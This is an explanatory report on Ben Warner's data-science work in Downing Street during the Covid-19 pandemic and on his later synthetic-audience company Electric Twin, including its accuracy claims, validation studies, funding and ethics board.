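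Number 10 could not recover Warner's emails from 30 September to 16 November, so his account relies partly on memory and on other people's copies. If his account is right, he corrected the error promptly and told the people who most needed to know. But he had put an unreviewed graph into slides meant to persuade, and the slides had gone round Number 10 and the Cabinet Office before the correction. He later wrote that "someone" should have redrawn the graph with a shaded band between the lowest and highest predictions, which he was well placed to do himself.

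Checks improved soon afterwards. In November Harrison's team took over the data for press conferences, and the Royal Statistical Society nominated two experts to a group that reviewed the charts.

### The toy model

In early January 2021 Number 10 asked for a simple model of the epidemic that ministers and officials could run themselves. Warner opposed this because he thought such a model would give ministers a false picture. SPI-M's experts struggled to capture the real epidemic even with far more complex models. He preferred to have McLean or another modeller talk ministers through the results.

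There was a reasonable case for building the model. Harrison wrote that other simple models were already circulating, including a commercial one in which expert reviewers had found fundamental flaws. A government model would at least come with checks and warnings. The Joint Biosecurity Centre built it with help from several teams, including 10DS, and McLean checked its quality. Users could change a few assumptions, such as how fast people were vaccinated, and see roughly how hospital admissions would respond. The designers removed the numbers from the chart axes so that nobody would mistake the curves for forecasts.

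The safeguards soon failed. On 20 January, some of the model's outputs were discussed at a strategy meeting with Johnson and the Chancellor, Rishi Sunak, and Sunak asked to see the model run beyond the spring. The Treasury then adapted it to cover a longer period without consulting the people who had built and checked it.

Extending an epidemic model is risky because small errors compound. Over three rounds of infection, infections grow about 1.7-fold if each case leads to 1.2 new ones, and about 2.7-fold if each leads to 1.4. After twelve rounds the figures are about 9 and 57, a sixfold difference.

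On 25 January McLean wrote to Warner that the Treasury had changed the model after she checked it, and that on disease modelling "they are on their own". Civil Service World's *Science adviser sounded alarm over Treasury modelling, Covid Inquiry told* reports that Warner forwarded this to Philip Duffy, a senior Treasury official, and warned that Sunak might receive misleading advice. Duffy answered that nobody was trying to mislead anyone. Warner maintained that he was questioning the Treasury's expertise, not its honesty.

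Harrison's group declined to extend the model, offered to put Sunak's questions to SPI-M, and set up a body to govern the model's use. Harrison told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the model was "absolutely not to inform decisions". That was the intention, but the 20 January meeting shows that Warner had good reason to doubt the model would be kept out of decisions.

### Was he fair to the Treasury and the Cabinet Office?

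Warner considered the lack of economic modelling in decisions the biggest gap of the pandemic. In his second statement, he called the Treasury the weakest department in the cross-government work on data and recalled that the business department had lent it a data scientist. He also wrote that he did not think he had seen "epi-macro" modelling, which models an epidemic and the economy together, from any department.

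Lombardelli, of the Treasury, gave the UK Covid-19 Inquiry a different account. She said her department had used a good deal of modelling, including epi-macro models, and had shared its analysis "very, very freely". It could not put a single figure on the economic cost of a lockdown because nobody knew what would have happened without one. People had begun to stay at home before the government told them to, so some of the economic damage would have happened anyway.

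Harrison's evidence helps to reconcile the two. He learned only while preparing for his hearing in November 2025 that the Treasury had built an epi-macro model in the summer of 2020. If Harrison, who led the Taskforce's analysis, had not heard of it, Warner could easily have assumed that work he was not shown did not exist. The evidence better supports Warner on what reached decision-makers. Harrison wrote in January 2022 that it was "an embarrassment" to have a suite of epidemic models and nothing equivalent for the economy. He also found the Treasury less open than other departments, although he said it provided valuable challenge and his team's best work depended on its cooperation.

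Warner was just as blunt about the Cabinet Office, telling Cummings and Case in September 2020 that the Taskforce's analytical team had been weak throughout and needed a director general. Harrison, who took that post a month later, also remembered the autumn as a low point, but described the team as exhausted and understaffed, with no established way to settle disagreements between departments. He introduced weekly meetings of the main analytical teams and asked them to agree on what the evidence showed before ministers met. Warner had made a similar proposal in October, for short, regularly updated statements of what the government knew. He regarded Harrison's appointment as the key step towards fixing the problems.

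### Leaving Number 10

Cummings left in November 2020 after a row inside Number 10. Maddox notes in *Dominic Cummings’ exit gives Boris Johnson a chance to explain his vision* that Cummings told the BBC he had always meant to make himself largely redundant within a year. From December Warner reported to Dan Rosenfield, Johnson's new chief of staff, and continued to work largely on his own initiative. In the spring he helped organise a critical review of the planned app for proving Covid-19 status. The reviewers pointed out that scanning everyone's code would cause delays at borders and large events, and the developers added a simple green tick.

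Warner says he left on 18 May 2021. He wrote that he had achieved most of his initial goals and that, if he stayed, he would become "a friction or a crutch" to the people he had helped to bring in. He said he chose the date because it was almost exactly 18 months after he joined, though it was just over 17 months.

*The Times* reported on 28 May that Warner was leaving, two days after Cummings had attacked Johnson before a committee of MPs and praised Warner's part in the first lockdown. The Russian state outlet Sputnik International summarised that report in *'Clearout of Anyone Linked With Dom'* (2021), which quotes one insider who called his departure a "clear out of anyone linked with Dom" amid fears of leaks. Other sources said that it had been planned for months.

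If Warner's date is right, he left eight days before Cummings testified, so the testimony cannot have caused his departure, though a wider clear-out could have begun before then. *The Times* also reported that staff had until the end of 28 May to sign his leaving card, which may mean that he stopped work before he formally left. Warner's own explanation fits better with his actions since the previous summer, when he began to hand 10DS over to a civil servant.

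It is harder to reconcile with his own assessment of the government he was leaving. In his closing reflections he wrote that if the pandemic happened again, the government would make different mistakes but perform about as well overall. Ministers still received large packs of data when they needed short explanations of what the data meant, and most analytical teams were still too small. The goals he had achieved were mainly appointments: Gilbert at 10DS, Harrison at the Taskforce, and the analysts around them.

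## Electric Twin, from 2023 to the present

Warner left Number 10 in May 2021. He and Alex Cooper became directors of Electric Twin Ltd on 28 September 2023, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for ELECTRIC TWIN LTD (15173006)*. There are few records of his work in the 28 months between, none with a firm date, and LSE's biography goes straight from Downing Street to the company.

Former officials have to ask for advice before they take certain jobs, and departments publish the decisions. The Cabinet Office's *business appointment rules advice, July to September 2021* (2022) covers several people who had worked at Number 10, including a former deputy chief of staff, but not Warner. Its *business appointment rules advice, October to December 2021* (2022) records that the department made no decisions in those three months. Either he took no job in those six months that needed advice,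 or the advice came at another time.

The Cabinet Office's *Annual Publication of Relevant Special Adviser Interests* (2021) lists Warner's shareholding in Faculty and records that he had to stay out of anything that could benefit the company. The list covers August 2020 to March 2021, so it does not show what he stayed out of in the spring of 2020, when Faculty was doing its early Covid-19 work.

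### Why Warner and Cooper started the company

Cooper, the chief executive, is a former military commander who set up the UK's mass testing for Covid-19, according to BusinessCloud. Government Transformation describes him as director of mass testing at the health department, while Research Live's *Electric Twin raises $10m in funding round* places him at 10 Downing Street. He and Warner met while coordinating the pandemic response, so he probably dealt with both the department and Downing Street.

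The founders each say they started Electric Twin because the government made pandemic decisions with too little information. Speaking to Cullen (2025) in *Future Tested First*, Warner praised the national survey of infections but said the government "fell down" on human behaviour. It did not know how people would react to a policy, or which policy would get the behaviour it needed. During the first lockdown his team could buy survey data quickly under emergency rules, but he told Government Transformation that this route had closed by the second and third. He told Kay-McClean that good analysis that takes eight weeks is no longer valuable if the decision has already been made.

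Warner thinks Electric Twin's software would have let the Prime Minister test ideas in seconds. This is doubtful for the most important decision, whether to lock down in March 2020. Nobody in Britain had lived through a lockdown by then, so a model would have had no survey answers about one to learn from. The software might have been more useful that autumn, after months of surveys on how people behaved under restrictions.

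### How a synthetic audience works

A synthetic audience is an AI model built to answer questions as a chosen group of real people would. Electric Twin describes its product in Greenbook's *Electric Twin*, an entry in a directory for market researchers. Two competitors, neuroflash and Artificial Societies, have summarised the company's more technical material. The process has four steps:

1. The client supplies research it already has, such as surveys, focus group transcripts and data on how its customers behave. Electric Twin checks that there is enough to work with.
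2. The company combines this with large language models and findings from social science to create personas, which are simulated people who together resemble the client's audience.
3. It puts questions to the personas that real people have already answered, using answers it kept out of the model, and compares the results.
4. The client's staff type in their own questions, get answers in seconds and ask follow-up questions.

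A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict which words come next. The usual method in simulated surveys is to give the model a description of a person, often with some of that person's earlier answers, and have it predict the answer to a new question. The software repeats this for each simulated person and adds up the results. If a customer has said in a survey that she shops at discount supermarkets and worries about her bills, the model can make a reasonable guess about how she would react to a price rise, even if no survey ever asked her. The Greenbook entry does not explain how far Electric Twin's method differs from this.

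The best-documented customer is *The Times*. Electric Twin's team worked for months with the newspaper's data and insight staff to build a model of its readers. *The Times* then tested the model on a tenth of its data that it had held back, and the model scored 0.918, or about 92 per cent, according to Digiday. The newspaper has since used the model to help name a podcast. Chris Courtney-Smith, the newspaper's director of data operations, described the benefit as ten times the output from the same team.

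### What 96 per cent accuracy means

Electric Twin advertises accuracy of up to 96 per cent. The Greenbook entry gives the measure as "1-MAE", or one minus the mean absolute error. For a survey, this normally means averaging the gaps between the real and predicted percentages for each answer, then subtracting the result from 100.

In this example, which uses invented figures, a newspaper asks its readers to choose between five podcast names. The last column shows the score of someone who knows nothing about the readers and gives every name an equal share.

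| Name | Real readers | Synthetic audience | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28% | 22% | 20% |
| B | 24% | 30% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 24% | 20% |
| D | 16% | 12% | 20% |
| E | 12% | 12% | 20% |
| Average gap | | 4 points | 4.8 points |
| Accuracy | | 96% | 95.2% |

The synthetic audience is 96 per cent accurate but gets the most popular option wrong. It also scores barely higher than a guess that gives each of the five options an equal share, which does well here because opinion is spread fairly evenly. If 80 per cent of people answer yes to a question and 20 per cent answer no, a guess of equal shares scores only 70 per cent. A figure of 96 per cent is therefore hard to judge without knowing the questions and how well a simple guess would have scored on them.

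The score also doesn't mean that the model predicts 96 people out of 100 correctly, because individual errors can cancel out, as in an election forecast. The average can also hide large errors. A model that is 2 points out on 90 questions and 22 points out on another ten has an average error of 4 points, and the client may care most about one of the ten. The score does suggest that the model can usually distinguish a popular idea from an unpopular one, but the model is much less useful for choosing between two ideas with nearly equal support.

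According to neuroflash's summary of the company's fuller results, Electric Twin scored 95.5 per cent on 1-MAE and 92 per cent on a stricter measure called NDAM in a test with 11,000 personas from the UK and the US. On 1-MAE, panels of volunteers who had signed up to take surveys scored 97.5 per cent, the survey platform Prolific 96 per cent, and Amazon's MTurk, where people do small online tasks for pay, 93 per cent. When real people answered the same question twice, their answers matched at about 94 per cent on NDAM. By the company's own figures, its synthetic audience performs about as well as an average online panel and somewhat worse than the best.

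The claimed speed advantage grew tenfold in five months. In February 2026 BusinessCloud reported that answers came 10,000 times faster than with traditional research, and by July the figure in Government Transformation was 100,000. An answer in 24 seconds is 100,000 times faster than a four-week survey, which takes about 2.4 million seconds, but this comparison leaves out the time needed to build the audience, which was months at *The Times*. An ordinary survey would be quicker for a single question, so the advantage comes from asking the same audience many questions.

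### Tests against real people

Warner and Michael Muthukrishna, a professor of economic psychology at LSE and New York University, led a study that compared the answers of Electric Twin's synthetic audience with those of human panels. It came out in July 2026. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study*, the researchers gave the same questionnaire to 7,755 people in the UK, recruited through seven online services. The questions covered personal finances, grocery shopping, social media and British military intervention in Ukraine.

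On most questions the synthetic answers fell within the range of the human ones, but that range was wide. The human samples differed significantly on all seven main questions, and by as much as 20 points on voting intention. If a party is on 25 per cent in one panel and 45 in another, synthetic figures of 30 and 40 are both within the range, though they can't both be close to the truth. The stronger result is that differences between the human panels shrank by more than 80 per cent once the researchers had weighted the samples by age, gender, education and past vote, so most of the disagreement came from who was in each sample.

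The study was not independent, because Electric Twin paid for it and Warner, the company's co-founder, helped to lead it. Both authors hold shares in the company and, according to neuroflash, Muthukrishna is also its paid scientific adviser. Warner has been a visiting senior fellow at LSE since March 2025, and press reports presented the work as an LSE study. In Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study*, he said that the study had "independent oversight". As safeguards, the authors registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards, and a separate polling firm, Stack Data Strategy, ran the human survey.

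Researchers outside the company have been more cautious, though they tested other systems. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested simulated copies of real people, each built from one person's answers to more than 500 questions. The copies did only slightly better than a language model that knew nothing about the person. The average correlation between a copy's answers and the real person's was 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The copies therefore accounted for about 4 per cent (0.20 squared) of the variation in people's answers.

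An earlier study of more than 1,000 people had looked much better, with a relative accuracy of 85 per cent. That figure is the copies' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers. If people give the same answer 80 per cent of the time, a copy that is right 68 per cent of the time scores 85 per cent. The earlier study used copies built from interviews and tested them on a standard American social survey, so the two results may differ because of the source material, the questions or both.

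Even if Electric Twin predicted individuals poorly, it could still get the totals right, and most of its customers want totals. Weak individual predictions matter more when a client looks at a small group or asks the personas why they gave an answer.

In August 2026 researchers at Prolific reported a test in which they asked 996 people in the US political opinion and consumer questions, and tried to reproduce the answers with language models. They first gave the models no information about the people, then their demographic details, and finally interview transcripts as well. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports their conclusion that simulation suits exploratory research but is no substitute for measurement. Prolific sells access to human respondents, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Gallup, the American polling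 company, has built simulated respondents from interviews with about 1,000 members of its panel and is checking them against its conventional surveys. It will consider wider uses only if the evidence supports them.

Warner's position is close to Prolific's. He told Kay-McClean that synthetic audiences are "an additional tool in most cases, rather than a replacement", and after the July study he recommended them for exploratory work. He has also warned against "innovation theatre", meaning new technology that could be removed without changing anyone's job. At other times he has gone further. He told Cullen in 2025 that Electric Twin was faster than existing methods "with the same accuracy", and the Greenbook entry advertises research without survey design or recruitment. The more modest claims better fit the evidence and the way the product works, since someone has to survey real people before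 Electric Twin can build or check an audience.

### Money, staff and customers

Electric Twin announced about £10 million of funding in February 2026. According to Startup Mag, the venture capital firm Atomico led a £7 million round, and the company had raised the other £3 million earlier without announcing it. Tech.eu's *Electric Twin expands AI audience platform with $14M round* (2026) gives the two parts as $10 million and $4 million. Later reports, including UKTN's *Former head of the Civil Service joins British AI startup*, wrongly treat the total as a single round led by Atomico. The individual investors include Marc Andreessen, the American venture capitalist, Eric Salama, a former head of the market research group Kantar, and Louis Mosley, who runs the data company Palantir's business in the UK and Europe.

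Electric Twin is small for its field. Simile, a rival that builds simulated consumers, raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers*). The round was about 14 times the total funding Electric Twin had announced.

By spring 2026 Electric Twin had 20 people. Warner runs the technical side. He described his job to Kay-McClean as making sure the team understands the customer's problem and its separate projects fit together, more than deciding what the solution should be. The company names News UK, which publishes *The Times*, and the telecoms company Lebara as customers. In September 2026 the Greenbook entry also mentioned unnamed clients in financial technology and retail, and reported that the company had run 50,000 evaluations, up from the 40,000 BusinessCloud reported in February.

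### Selling to government and the ethics board

Government is not on that list of customers, although Warner told Government Transformation that he "desperately" wants to help it. He thinks synthetic audiences would be especially useful to the Treasury, which cannot try out a policy on the public because word of it would move the markets. He sees procurement as the obstacle, because a supplier has to get onto approved lists and fill in so many documents that "there's almost a whole industry just to get in". He argues that civil servants are no longer trusted to spend their own budgets well.

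A small company has good reason to complain about this. But procurement rules also exist to prevent favouritism, which critics suspected when the government awarded opinion research contracts without competition in 2020.

In June 2026 Simon Case, the former Cabinet Secretary, joined Electric Twin's ethics board. He is an adviser, not a director, though Government Transformation refers to the ethics board simply as the company's board. The Civil Service Commission's *Unpaid appointment with Electric Twin* (2026) sets out the terms. He is unpaid and expects about two meetings a year. Until 31 March 2027 he may not lobby the government for the company, use his contacts to win it business or advise it on government contracts.

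Case advises on the ethics of the technology, and the main worry is that governments, companies or campaigns could use it to steer people. A campaign could try hundreds of versions of a message on simulated voters and send real voters only the most persuasive one, and nobody outside the campaign would see the rest. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, discusses simulated focus groups as a tool that campaigns are starting to use. Warner worked on campaign data in 2016 and 2019. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute have similarly warned that governments' use of behavioural science could "diminish choice".

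Warner says that anyone who works on understanding people has to think about ethics all the time. He values Case because Case has helped a Prime Minister with hard, real choices. Cooper likewise points, in Research Live's *Former UK Civil Service head to advise Electric Twin*, to Case's experience of advising a Prime Minister on ethics. Neither founder names a use that the company would refuse, such as targeting voters in an election. A board that meets twice a year also could not review individual projects as they come in.
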